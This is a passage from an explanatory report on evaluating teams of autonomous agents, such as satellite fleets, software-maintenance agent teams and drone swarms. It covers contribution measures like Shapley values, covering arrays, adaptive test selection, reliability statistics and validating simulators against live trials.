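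At the next stage, the satellites are grey boxes. Block diagrams show the tasks each agent performs, the software that might carry them out, and the data testers could collect while it runs. The researchers now clearly define the communication channels between satellites and consider possible teaming strategies. With this detail, testers can add agent-level measures to the mission-level ones. In the shipping fleet, they could measure how long a satellite takes to act on a neighbour's message, or the share of vessels it lists as covered without a recent sighting.

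The lost tanker shows the difference between the two stages. Black-box measures would reveal that satellites 7 and 8 kept turning towards the tanker and away again, and grey-box measures that both had listed it as covered when neither was watching it.

Porter and colleagues divide an agent's work differently, into decisions that set goals or constraints, decisions about what the current situation is, and decisions about what to do next. Satellite 7 had the right goal, and its action would have been sensible if the tanker had already been covered, but it misjudged the situation. If testers had scored only its choice of actions, it would have done well.

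The fire-plume project stops at grey boxes. Its researchers leave measuring individual agents' cognitive abilities, and relating them to mission performance, to later work. Testers who follow the method therefore get a list of candidate measures but still have to check which ones correlate with the team's results.

Without that check, evaluators can miss a bad team result because the individual agents score well. Suppose two satellites can each examine ten of 20 suspicious vessels, and each correctly identifies nine of its ten, for a score of 90 per cent. If they divide the vessels between them, the team identifies 18 of the 20, which is also 90 per cent. If both examine the same ten, their individual scores don't change, but the team identifies at most ten of the 20, or 50 per cent.

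Improving one agent's score can also leave the team's output unchanged. In the software-maintenance team, suppose the two coders each finish six changes a day and the reviewer can check 12. If a new model doubles the coders' output to 24 changes a day, the reviewer still checks only 12, so the team delivers no more than before and the review queue grows by 12 changes a day.

### Measuring one member's contribution

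An owner may want to know whether an agent is worth its cost, or which agent to improve first. Porter and colleagues recommend that testers of human-machine teams start with methods that behavioural scientists and sports statisticians already use for human teams. Sports statisticians have long had to separate a player's value from that of their teammates.

The simplest method is removal, in which testers run the team with and without the agent and compare the results. This works well for agents that do similar jobs side by side, but it can mislead when agents work in sequence. If testers remove either the reviewer or the deployer from the software-maintenance team, the team can release nothing, so its result falls to zero. By this measure, each agent is worth the team's entire output, whether it does its job well or badly.

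Replacement avoids this problem by swapping the agent for a baseline agent, a simple substitute that does the same job by fixed rules, much as baseball statisticians compare a player with a readily available substitute. The software-maintenance team's testers could replace the reviewer with a script that accepts any change that passes the automated tests. If the share of lasting fixes drops from 82 to 74 per cent, the reviewer's judgement adds eight percentage points over the script. This difference depends on the baseline, so testers need to choose the baseline before the trial and report it with the result.

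Both methods examine an agent's value in a single team, with all the other members present. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a cooperative game, covers every smaller team as well. Imagine that the agents join one at a time. Each agent's marginal contribution is the amount by which the team's result rises when it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of this amount over all the possible orders of joining. For agent *i* in a team of *n* agents:

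φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a group of agents that does not include *i*, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the result the group achieves on its own. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the members of S join before *i*.

Suppose the testers simulate three satellites searching for 100 planted vessels. Satellites 1 and 2 have wide-view cameras and watch much of the same water. Satellite 3 has a narrow-view camera, which finds few vessels by itself but can identify those the others have spotted. The numbers are fictional.

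| Satellites in the team | Vessels identified |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 alone | 40 |
| 2 alone | 40 |
| 3 alone | 10 |
| 1 and 2 | 50 |
| 1 and 3 | 70 |
| 2 and 3 | 70 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 85 |

Three satellites can join in six orders. In one order, satellite 1 joins first and adds 40 vessels. Satellite 3 joins next and raises the result from 40 to 70, adding 30. Satellite 2 joins last and raises the result from 70 to 85, adding 15. Each satellite's contribution in the other five orders is calculated the same way.

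| Order of joining | Added by satellite 1 | Added by satellite 2 | Added by satellite 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 40 | 10 | 35 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 60 | 15 | 10 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 15 | 60 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 180 | 150 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 30 | 25 |

The three averages add up to 85, the result of the whole team. Solo scores of 40, 40 and 10 make satellite 3 look almost useless. Removing satellites one at a time makes it look the most important, because the team loses 35 vessels without satellite 3 but only 15 without satellite 1 or satellite 2. The two wide-view satellites can do much of each other's work, so removing one does little harm, but removing both would leave the team with ten vessels. Their Shapley values include credit for this shared work.

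The best measure depends on the decision. Removal shows which satellite's loss would hurt the team most, in this case satellite 3. The Shapley value is best for dividing credit or cost among all three. Replacement is best for deciding whether satellite 3's expensive software is worth buying. If the team identifies 78 vessels with simple pointing rules on satellite 3, the expensive software adds only seven. The other 28 of the 35 come from having a third satellite at all.

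Computing the Shapley value takes more runs for larger teams. The software-maintenance team has 32 possible groups, counting the empty one, and the fleet has 4,096, each of which needs enough runs for a reliable average. Testers therefore usually estimate the value in simulation from a random sample of joining orders. Many of the groups would never operate in practice, such as a software-maintenance team with no coder, which produces nothing. The result also depends on what the testers count. If they count vessels identified and ignore false alarms, a satellite that raises constant false alarms can get a high value. Because the Shapley value is an average over many runs, it cannot show which agent caused a particular failure.

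### Judging a team without a test oracle

All these measures require testers to recognise a good result. They had no oracle for the controller's choice to follow two tankers and let a trawler go. An unexpected choice may be a mistake or better than what an expert would have done. Porter and colleagues call for methods to "differentiate brilliance from blunders", which becomes harder as systems grow more sophisticated.

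Even when testers don't know the right answer, they can check rules that hold regardless of it. For example, they can tell that a satellite released a vessel without a confirmation even if they don't know which vessel the controller should have followed. The "never" requirements are rules of this kind, and a program can check them in every log.

Testers can also compare two runs whose results should match. If they change only a vessel's name, the controller should give it the same priority. If they swap the labels of two identical satellites, the assignments should swap too. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Capsalis's advice to reword a request and check whether the handover still succeeds applies the same idea to language-model agents. Because these agents can behave differently from run to run, testers have to repeat both versions and compare success rates. Metamorphic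 tests catch inconsistency but not mistakes made consistently, so a controller that ignored every trawler would pass both the vessel-name and satellite-label tests.

To catch consistent mistakes, testers need some standard of good performance. In simulation, they know which vessels carry contraband, so they can calculate what a controller with perfect knowledge would have achieved. They can also run a simple rule for comparison, such as always following the largest vessel. Suppose that over 1,000 simulated days the simple rule catches 620 smugglers, perfect knowledge would catch 900, and the fleet's controller catches 780. The controller catches 160 more than the simple rule, which is 57 per cent of the 280 more that perfect knowledge would catch. Testers can set a threshold for this percentage without having to judge individual decisions. Its usefulness depends on whether the simulated smugglers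 behave like real ones.

For the software-maintenance team, testers judge the repaired program by what it does, not by comparing its code with a model answer. People who have not seen the team's fix write tests from the original bug report, and the agents never see those tests. Any change that passes them and breaks nothing else counts as a fix. Weak tests will let bad fixes through, which is one reason the requirement also includes a 30-day wait to see whether anyone undoes the change.

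Some decisions still need human judgement. The coastguard could show five experienced patrol officers what the controller knew when the three vessels went dark, and ask each separately which two to follow. The officers should not learn that the trawler was carrying weapons, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to judge it by its result. If all five choose the same two vessels, testers can use that answer as the oracle for this scenario. If the officers split three to two, the testers have found a gap in the requirements that no trial can fill. The coastguard then has to decide how to rank tankers and trawlers, write the rule down, and have the testers run the scenario again.

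## Choosing which conditions to test

The fleet's operating envelope includes several sizes of vessel, waves of up to 4 metres and the loss of any two satellites. A requirement that covers the envelope has to hold in every combination of these conditions, but testers can run only a small share of the combinations. They call each condition they vary a factor, and each value it can take a level. The combinations they choose determine which faults they can find and what they can conclude if every test passes.

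### How the combinations multiply

The number of possible tests is the product of the number of levels of each factor. A satellite radio with three power settings, four data rates and five temperatures has 60 combinations, and a script can run them all overnight. If each complete satellite has three factors of its own (battery charge, camera condition and link quality) with three levels each, one satellite has 27 combinations, two have 729, and twelve have about 1.5 × 10¹⁷. A simulator that ran a thousand combinations a second would need almost five million years to finish the tests for twelve satellites. Factors that the whole fleet shares, such as weather and shipping, multiply the total again.

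Exhaustive testing is therefore practical for a radio but not for a mission. Even clean results for every radio and camera cannot replace tests of the whole team, because, as the review *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) concludes, testers cannot infer collective failures from the scores of single agents. Repeating one convenient exercise is not enough either. According to DoD's guidebook, repeating a test under the same conditions shows how much a system's performance varies, but not how it performs in other conditions.

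Before choosing combinations, testers have to list the factors, because no method will test a factor that nobody listed. They also divide continuous factors into levels. If they test waves of 0.5, 2 and 4 metres, they can miss a fault that occurs only at 3 metres. Finally, they record constraints, which are combinations that tests must exclude because they are impossible or outside the envelope.

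### Factorial designs

A full factorial design includes every combination of levels. Testers can use the results to calculate the average effect of each factor, as well as interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. A full factorial is the best choice when there are few factors and each run takes few resources, or when testers need to know how large each effect is.

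A fractional factorial design tests only a chosen subset of the possible combinations of conditions. This reduces the number of runs but causes aliasing, where two effects produce the same pattern in the results, so testers cannot tell them apart.

In a fictional example, testers want to know how cloud, vessel size and a new version of the recognition software affect the time the fleet takes to identify a vessel. In fact, the new software makes no difference. A large vessel in clear weather takes 10 minutes to identify. Either cloud or a small vessel alone raises this to 14 minutes, but the two together raise it to 26. The testers run four of the eight combinations.

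| Run | Weather | Vessel | Software | Minutes to identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Large | New | 10 |
| 2 | Cloudy | Large | Old | 14 |
| 3 | Clear | Small | Old | 14 |
| 4 | Cloudy | Small | New | 26 |

The interaction between cloud and small vessels makes the new software look four minutes slower than the old, with an average of 18 minutes against 14. The new software is used only when both conditions are easy or both are hard, so its effect is aliased with that interaction. Over all eight runs, both versions would average 16 minutes.

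Designers try to alias the effects they care about only with interactions among many factors, because those interactions are usually small. With five factors at two levels, for example, they can choose 16 of the 32 runs so that no interaction of two or three factors distorts the estimate for a single factor. This works well for physical parts whose factors act mostly separately, but it is riskier for a team of agents, because the interactions that designers assume are negligible may be the ones testers most need to find.

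### Covering arrays

Testers who want to find failures, and do not need to measure effects, can use a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears at least once. The array's strength is *t*, so an array of strength two covers every pair. *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter, gives the example of a system with 20 factors at five levels each. Exhaustive testing would take about 95 trillion runs, but as few as 45 can cover every pair because each run covers many pairs at once. Lanus and colleagues note that the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

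According to *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020), if every run gives the expected result, no fault involves *t* or fewer factors. This guarantee covers only the listed factors and levels. It assumes that the test oracle recognises every failure and that a faulty combination fails every time.

The fleet's testers could apply the method to four factors with three levels each. These factors have 81 (3⁴) combinations, but the nine runs below cover every pair of levels from any two factors.

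| Run | Vessel | Cloud | Lost links | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tanker | Clear | None | Light |
| 2 | Tanker | Broken | One | Normal |
| 3 | Tanker | Overcast | Two | Heavy |
| 4 | Trawler | Clear | One | Heavy |
| 5 | Trawler | Broken | Two | Light |
| 6 | Trawler | Overcast | None | Normal |
| 7 | Small boat | Clear | Two | Normal |
| 8 | Small boat | Broken | None | Heavy |
| 9 | Small boat | Overcast | One | Light |

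Four factors form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, for a total of 54. Each run covers six of these, so nine runs cover all 54 exactly once. The factors also form four groups of three, each with 27 combinations, for a total of 108. Each run covers four of these, so the array covers only 36.

One of the 72 is a small boat under overcast sky with two links lost. Suppose three satellites pass over the trial area. One clear view is enough to recognise any vessel, and a tanker is large enough to recognise through gaps in the cloud. But to recognise a small boat under overcast sky, the fleet has to combine the views of two satellites. It can still do this with one link lost, because two satellites remain, but it fails with two lost.

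The nine runs never reveal this fault, although they test every pair of the conditions that cause it. Runs 3, 7 and 9 each include two of the three conditions, and all succeed. Run 9 has a small boat under an overcast sky, but only one lost link. Run 7 has a small boat and two lost links, but a clear sky. Run 3 has an overcast sky and two lost links, but the vessel is a tanker.

An array of strength three would find the fault but needs 27 runs instead of nine. Strength four would need all 81. If testers already suspect a combination from the hazard analysis, they can add it to the nine as a tenth run. When a run fails, they still have to work out which combination caused the failure. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes an extended design, the locating array, that lets them identify it.

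Constraints can remove most of the reduction in runs. Suppose the testers treat each of the fleet's twelve links as a factor that is either working or lost. An array of seven runs can cover every pair of levels, including all 66 pairs of lost links, but the testers must cut five or more links in at least one of those runs. The fleet's requirements don't cover operation with fewer than ten satellites in contact, so a failure in that run would not be evidence against the fleet. If the testers may cut no more than two links per run, each run covers at most one pair of lost links, and they need 66 runs.

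### How many factors real faults involve

The strength an array needs depends on how many conditions have to coincide before a fault appears. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began investigating this in 1999 with 15 years of medical device recalls. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in the agency's studies up to 2004, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* reports that, for a web server, single values caused about 40 per cent of failures and pairs caused another 30 per cent, while three factors or fewer accounted for almost 90 per cent in total.

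NIST (2016) stated that neither its own researchers nor others had found a failure that needed more than six factors to trigger it. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. It advises covering combinations of four to six factors, because in several studies such tests detected every fault that exhaustive testing detected. NIST does not claim that this finds every defect, and an older NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive".

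The rule is based on failure data from conventional software. Tutorial slides by SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, plot these data, which come from medical devices, browsers, servers, databases and network security, not from teams of agents. The slides offer a partial explanation, which is that faults in untested software seem to follow the same distribution as the number of conditions in the program's branches. A neural network's behaviour comes from training rather than written branches, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the rule to hold for it.

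There is also reason to expect faults in teams to involve more factors. Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff compared simple software bugs with "Mandelbugs", which depend on indirect conditions and are hard to reproduce. Their analysis suggests that more factors must interact to trigger a Mandelbug. Many coordination faults are Mandelbugs. The fleet lost its tanker only because two satellites could both see it, both were free to turn, and each received the other's plan after both had turned. An array of strength two could easily miss that combination. Where simulation takes little compute, strength three or four is a safer minimum for a team, although no published failure counts for agent teams confirm that it is enough.

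*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) cites research that uses combinatorial testing to evaluate the robustness of individual language models. For teams of language-model agents, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) measures a different kind of coverage. It represents a team as a graph in which the points are agents and tools, and the links show which agents may delegate to which others and which tools each agent may or may not use. Testers then check how much of this graph their tests have exercised.

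The paper warns that success on whole tasks is not a reliable guide to structural coverage. The software-maintenance team could fix a hundred bugs in a row without the reviewer once sending a change back to a coder, so every test would pass without showing whether the return route worked. Measuring structural coverage would show that the route had not been tested. Testers still need to vary the conditions, because a route that works for short changes may fail for long ones when the reviewer is busy, and structural coverage would not reveal this.

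### Adaptive test selection

Factorial designs and covering arrays fix the list of runs in advance. In adaptive selection, testers run a small first set, fit a statistical model to the results, and use it to choose the next run, then update the model and repeat. This method suits tests that are expensive and have few clear right answers, such as exercises with the whole fleet. DoD's guidebook also recommends sequential testing, and Bayesian statistics to combine new results with earlier knowledge.

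Brown, Cioba and Bogunovic (2024), in *Sample-efficient Bayesian Optimisation Using Known Invariances*, use a Gaussian process, a common kind of model that gives a predicted result, μ, and a measure of uncertainty, σ, for each untried condition. The upper confidence bound rule picks the condition with the highest μ + βσ, where β sets the weight given to uncertainty. Another rule, maximum variance reduction, picks the condition with the largest σ, regardless of μ.

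Engineers normally use such rules to find the best settings for a machine. A tester can use them to look for the worst conditions by making μ the predicted delay. Suppose the fleet has to report within 30 minutes and the model produces three candidate conditions for the next exercise. The numbers are fictional.

| Candidate | Predicted delay, μ (minutes) | Uncertainty, σ (minutes) | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
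| Trawler, overcast, heavy traffic | 28 | 1 | 30 |
| Small boat, broken cloud, one link lost | 22 | 5 | 32 |
| Tanker, clear, two links lost | 15 | 6 | 27 |

A tester who looks only at predictions would choose the trawler, and one who looks only at uncertainty would choose the tanker. With β set to 2, upper confidence bound selects the small boat, which has a moderate predicted delay but could plausibly miss the deadline. If the exercise takes 23 minutes, the model's uncertainty about that condition and similar ones falls, and upper confidence bound will probably select the trawler next.

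Adaptive selection does not guarantee coverage, because the model assumes that similar conditions give similar results. This assumption fails when a small change in conditions triggers a fault. If the controller succeeds with small boats under an overcast sky, and with two links lost in clear weather, the model might confidently predict success when small boats, an overcast sky and two lost links occur together. Lanus and colleagues therefore start their simulation tests of the controller with a high-strength covering array, then add adaptive runs where uncertainty is high or performance changes abruptly.

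Adaptive testing favours difficult conditions, so its failure rate can overstate the failure rate in service. A fleet that fails 12 of 40 adaptive runs, for example, may fail far less than 30 per cent of the time in service.

Researchers have begun to use feedback to choose tests for agent teams. *FLARE* (2026) presents a tool that generates test oracles for a team of language-model agents and uses coverage to steer tests towards behaviour that earlier ones did not reach. In trials on open-source applications, the tool found ordinary crashes as well as failures specific to agent teams, such as incorrect tool use and faulty termination.

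For physical robots, test conditions may have to be chosen during the run itself. In *Scenario-based System Testing for Distributed Robotics Applications*, Peleska, Brüning, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain that a test of collaborating robots cannot be fully planned in advance when the inputs do not determine the robots' behaviour. Their prototype therefore selects each step as the test unfolds. Their example of robots on a salvage mission shows how the tool works, but not how many faults it finds.

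### Identical agents and equivalent tests

A list of tests for a team can contain the same test many times under different labels. Lanus and colleagues give the example of two satellites with the same equipment and software in different orbital positions. If testers list the satellites as separate factors, a covering array may include one run with satellite 1 in the first position and satellite 2 in the second, and another run with the two swapped. The second run adds no information unless damage or learning has made the satellites different.

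Twelve satellites can fill twelve positions in 12!, or 479,001,600, ways. These arrangements are all equivalent if the satellites are interchangeable, but more of them become distinct as the satellites come to differ. If one satellite has a damaged camera, there are 12 distinct arrangements, one for each position it could occupy. If another also has a worn radio, there are 132. Once all twelve have learned different things, all 479,001,600 are distinct.

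Testers can write constraints that forbid the duplicates, but applying them to a large fleet takes a lot of computation. Lanus and colleagues hypothesize that building an ordering of the factors into the array would avoid generating the duplicates, but they do not construct such an array.

Cassels and Godbole (2018) had already studied a related problem in *Covering Arrays for Equivalence Classes of Words*, where they define arrays in which only the sum of the levels matters. In their example of a circuit with on-off switches, the runs must cover four cases for any three switches (none, one, two and three of them on), instead of the eight an ordinary array must cover. For a large number of switches, *n*, they prove that about 2.7 log₂ *n* runs are enough, compared with the limit of 7.56 log₂ *n* they quote for ordinary arrays.

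These arrays would suit identical satellites that are either in contact or out of contact. They remove only part of the duplication, because they still cover every group of three satellites when one group would be enough if all twelve were alike. The proofs establish how many runs are enough but do not list the runs.

For adaptive selection, Brown and colleagues put the symmetry into the statistical model. The model relies on a formula called a kernel, which measures how similar two conditions are. They replace it with an average over all the rearrangements that should make no difference:

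k_G(x, y) = (1 / |G|) × Σ k(σ(x), y)

Here k is the ordinary kernel, x and y are two conditions, and G is the set of rearrangements, which has |G| members. The sum runs over every rearrangement σ in G (σ does not mean uncertainty here). With the new kernel, a result for one arrangement also updates the model's predictions for equivalent arrangements.

Brown and colleagues tried the method on a simulated fusion reactor with 12 identical launchers, which drive current through the plasma. Each simulation took several hours. Averaging over all 12! orders of the launchers would have taken too much computation, so they used only the 24 that move the launchers in blocks of three. Even with this partial symmetry, the method found high-performing designs that the ordinary method missed.

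They also tried restricting the search to one ordering of the inputs, similar to what Lanus and colleagues suggest. On an artificial problem with six interchangeable inputs, this did no better than ignoring the symmetry, because the model could not apply results across the boundary of the restricted region. This favors the averaged kernel for adaptive selection, but it does not count against using an ordering in covering arrays, which involve no statistical model.

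When Brown and colleagues made the objective slightly asymmetric, as it would be if the launchers came to differ, the symmetric model still worked almost as well as one that allowed for the difference. This is encouraging for satellites with light wear. However, the researchers were looking for the best settings, and finding faults is a different problem. If one satellite has learned to ignore small boats, a model that treats all twelve as alike will use the other eleven's good results to predict how the faulty one performs.

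Testers therefore need evidence that the agents are interchangeable before dropping equivalent runs. *Symmetry Preservation in Swarms of Oblivious Robots with Limited Visibility* (2024) proves that relabelling the robots does not change how a swarm moves if each robot responds only to the others' positions and cannot tell which robot is which. The robots are also "oblivious", meaning they keep no memory of earlier rounds. The fleet's satellites have names and memories, so their testers would have to give all twelve the same software and memory before each run. The software team's two coders are likewise interchangeable only while they have the same model, instructions, tools and stored memory.

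### Repeated trials of agents that behave randomly

Covering arrays come from a field in which the same input normally gives the same result. JMP's *Overview of Covering Arrays* (2026), a guide to statistical software, calls repeat runs wasteful for this reason. Language-model agents and physical robots are less consistent. If a combination causes a failure in one run out of five, a single run has an 80 per cent chance of missing the fault. Testers need 14 runs of that combination to have at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fail, because the chance of missing the fault in all 14 is 0.8¹⁴, or about 0.04.

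Repeating the nine-run array 14 times would take 126 runs and would never test a small boat under an overcast sky with two links lost. A better plan uses different arrays. The 81 combinations divide into nine arrays of nine runs, each of which covers every pair. Running all nine arrays and then repeating five of them also takes 126 runs and tests every pair 14 times, but it tests every combination of three factors at least three times too.

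Finding faults is a separate task from estimating how often the team will succeed in service. For the estimate, suppose a team has a true success rate of R and trials are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then Rⁿ. With R = 0.95, this chance first falls below 0.05 at 59 trials (0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048), so the fleet would have to find 59 vessels out of 59 to demonstrate 95 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence.

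A rule that allows no failures often rejects good teams. A team with a true success rate of 98 per cent has only a 30 per cent chance of passing 59 trials out of 59. If the testers instead run 124 trials and allow two failures, a pass supports the same claim, and this team's chance of passing rises to about 55 per cent. The table gives the number of trials needed at 95 per cent confidence.

| Reliability to demonstrate | No failures allowed | One failure allowed | Two failures allowed |
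|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95 per cent | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99 per cent | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to permit before they start. If they plan 59 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 93, they give a poor team two chances to pass.

The trials must also represent the conditions of service. A covering array does not, by design, because it tests rare conditions as often as common ones. Suppose the fleet misses half of all small boats and nothing else. Small boats appear in a third of the nine runs, so if the array were repeated many times, the fleet would fail about 17 per cent of runs. If only one vessel in twenty at sea is a small boat, the fleet would miss 2.5 per cent of vessels in service. To estimate performance in service, testers draw conditions at random in the proportions they expect at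 sea. If a requirement applies to each size of vessel separately, as the fleet's 90 per cent detection requirement does, testers need 29 successes for each size.

Independent results are harder to get from a team than from a single machine. Suppose the fleet carries out five exercises, and in each one all twelve satellites complete their tasks. If the 60 successes were independent, they would support a reliability of 95 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But the satellites in an exercise share the weather, the controller and much of their software. If one shared condition decides whether all twelve succeed, the testers have only five independent successes. These support a reliability of just 55 per cent at the same confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

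Most cases fall between these extremes. Statisticians approximate the effective number of trials by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of results in each exercise and ρ is their correlation, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With *m* = 12 and ρ = 0.2, the 60 results count as about 19 independent trials. If every satellite has succeeded, though, testers cannot estimate ρ from the results because there are no failures to show whether satellites tend to fail together. Unless earlier tests provide a value, it is more cautious to count each exercise as one trial. For a measure of the whole team, such as whether a patrol crew reached the smuggler, each exercise produces only one result.

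Trials of the software team can lose their independence without anyone noticing. If the team handles 59 bug reports in one session, its memory of the first may help or mislead it on the other 58. Testers can make the trials independent by restoring the same starting memory before each report, but the results then show only how a freshly started team performs. To learn how the team performs after a month of work, testers need many separate month-long runs, each with its own sequence of reports and each counted as one trial.

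## Moving from simulation to live trials

After testers choose the conditions for a test, they decide whether to create them in a computer simulation, on a test bench or at sea. Simulations are cheap enough to cover many conditions, but realistic tests can cover only a few, so test teams use a series of increasingly realistic environments. The system moves to the next environment only after it reaches a result that the testers set in advance.

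The table shows this sequence for the satellite fleet, with fictional numbers.

| Step | What it can show | What it hides | Result that permits the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests on simulated inputs | Whether one program gives correct outputs for 100,000 images or messages | Slow processors, faulty sensors, other agents | The program meets its threshold for each size of vessel, and engineers have explained every crash |
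| Simulation of the whole team | Coordination faults in rare combinations of conditions | Anything the simulator's designers left out or got wrong | Over 50,000 simulated days, no satellite releases a vessel without a confirmed handover |
| Hardware in the loop | Whether the flight computers make decisions in time | Real light, motion and radio | Every decision takes under 2 seconds, and success rates are within 3 percentage points of the simulation |
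| Mixed live and virtual trials | How one real satellite and a real ground crew work with eleven simulated satellites | Physical effects between real and simulated machines, such as radio interference | The crew handles all 20 scenarios without losing a vessel |
| Small live team | Radio delay and lost messages among three real machines | Effects that appear only in larger teams | Measured delays and losses fall within the range the simulator uses |
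| Full team | Whether twelve satellites help patrol crews reach vessels | Conditions that did not occur during the trials | The owner permits service in the conditions tested |

A simulator that runs faster than real time can examine trillions of scenarios, according to DoD's guidebook on autonomous systems, but some decision software works properly only at normal speed. If the fleet's controller normally has two seconds to make a plan, a simulation running 100 times faster may give it only a fiftieth of a second. This is one reason testers use hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the software runs on the computer it will use in service, connected to a simulation that runs in real time.

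For mixed trials, DoD distinguishes live elements (real machines), virtual ones (simulated machines with real operators) and constructive ones (simulated machines with simulated operators). It recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and adding the others as the system matures.

The satellites cannot fly as a small team before launch, so their testers need surrogates, which are cheaper machines that stand in for them. Three aircraft could carry the satellites' cameras, radios and software over a trial area. These flights would expose the software to real weather and radio errors, but not to orbital motion.

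Published work on drone swarms often has plenty of evidence from the early steps and little from the later ones. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) tests 34 simulated drones that lose up to half their messages, and its simulator can reproduce any run exactly. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) reports outdoor and indoor results for five real drones, but from only one trial in each environment. The paper presents these results as proof of robust performance, but one success in one trial shows only that reliability is at least 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

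### A ten-drone swarm in simulation and in the field

In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) ran the same controller in simulation and on ten real drones. Each drone steers by its two most influential neighbours, and a setting called the alignment gain controls how strongly the drone copies their direction. At a low gain the drones stay together but point in different directions, and at a high gain they all fly the same way. In the critical region between the two, the swarm's shared direction fluctuates most and a small disturbance has a large effect.

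The researchers simulated each gain 100 times. On 9 and 10 April 2025 they flew the drones at a site near Bordeaux, inside a virtual arena 50 metres across, in winds of about 20 km/h with gusts up to 33 km/h. The software raised the gain by 0.025 every minute. In some flights an eleventh drone flew at the middle of the swarm as an intruder. Batteries limited each run to 15 or 20 minutes, and the team repeated every scenario at least twice.

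The real swarm went through the same states as the simulated one, but at different gains. The critical region lay between 0.05 and 0.075 in simulation and between 0.1 and 0.2 in the field. Alignment in simulation had levelled off by a gain of 0.1, so an engineer might have chosen that gain for steady flight. In the field, it would have put the swarm at the edge of the critical region, where its behaviour is least predictable. The intruder also disturbed the real swarm's alignment less than the simulation predicted. The smallest distance between drones, which matters most for collisions, was in the predicted range, but the field data were too noisy to show how it changed with the gain.

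Verdoucq and colleagues think the shift most likely came from their simplified model of a drone. They had fitted the model to real flights made up of straight segments, whereas drones in a swarm keep turning. They attribute the extra noise to radio delay, transmission errors and wind, which the simulator left out.

### Validating a simulator for a team

A simulator can reproduce one agent's behaviour well and still give wrong results for the team. Testers therefore validate the simulator against real measurements of one agent, then a pair, then larger groups. DoD advises testers to compare the variability of the results as well as the average.

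Radio delay shows why variability matters. Suppose a satellite takes 20 seconds to turn, and every simulated message takes 2 seconds to arrive. Real messages usually take 1 second, but one in 50 takes 51 seconds. Both averages are 2 seconds, but only a real message can arrive after the satellite has finished turning. Satellites 7 and 8 lost their tanker because each received the other's plan too late, a failure this simulator would never have reproduced.

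Interference causes messages to get lost in bursts. Suppose each message has a 5 per cent chance of getting lost and a satellite sends each handover confirmation three times. If the simulator drops messages independently, all three copies get lost about once in 8,000 handovers. If real bursts last longer than it takes to send all three copies, all three could get lost as often as once in 20 handovers. Testers can check for bursts by gradually increasing the number of radios transmitting at once and recording which messages get lost and when.

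Crowding depends on the size of the team, so a simulator validated on a small team may be wrong about a large one. Verdoucq and colleagues found in simulation that doubling the swarm from ten drones to twenty also doubled the gain at which its direction fluctuated most. Field results for ten drones would be weak evidence that a simulation of twenty is accurate. Satellites compete for time at ground stations, even though they are too far apart to get in each other's way physically, and testers can measure how the queue grows as more satellites report at once.

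Some interaction effects are easy to miss because each machine seems to work. In *Swarm sign language* (2026), drones signal to each other through their movements. The recognition software, trained only on synthetic data, scored 97.2 out of 100 at identifying signals from ideal flight paths and 92.5 on paths that real drones had flown. Its score for finding where signals began and ended fell from 97.0 to 87.0. A test that checked only how well the drones flew would not have measured this gap.

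A live trial can help validate how a simulator models an effect only if the testers record that effect. *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026) reports a flight of five drones in Toulouse in February 2026. The drones' data went through a controller, a mobile device, a Wi-Fi router and a ground computer, and commands returned the same way. The researchers did not study the total delay, so their results cannot show whether a simulator handles delay correctly.

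### Combining many simulated runs with a few live ones

Multi-fidelity testing combines results from tests that differ in realism into one estimate. Simply adding the runs together would let thousands of simulated successes obscure a few live failures. One solution is to report simulated and live results separately. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) takes all its statistics from simulated flights and reports each real flight individually, as a demonstration.

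Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use live trials to correct the simulator instead. They carry out a small number of live trials and recreate each one in simulation. The average difference within these pairs measures the simulator's bias, which they then remove from a much larger set of simulated runs. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

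μ = (1 / n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1 / N) × Σ fⱼ

Here *n* is the number of pairs, Yᵢ is the live result of pair *i*, and fᵢ is its simulated result. *N* is the number of additional simulated runs, and fⱼ is the result of additional run *j*.

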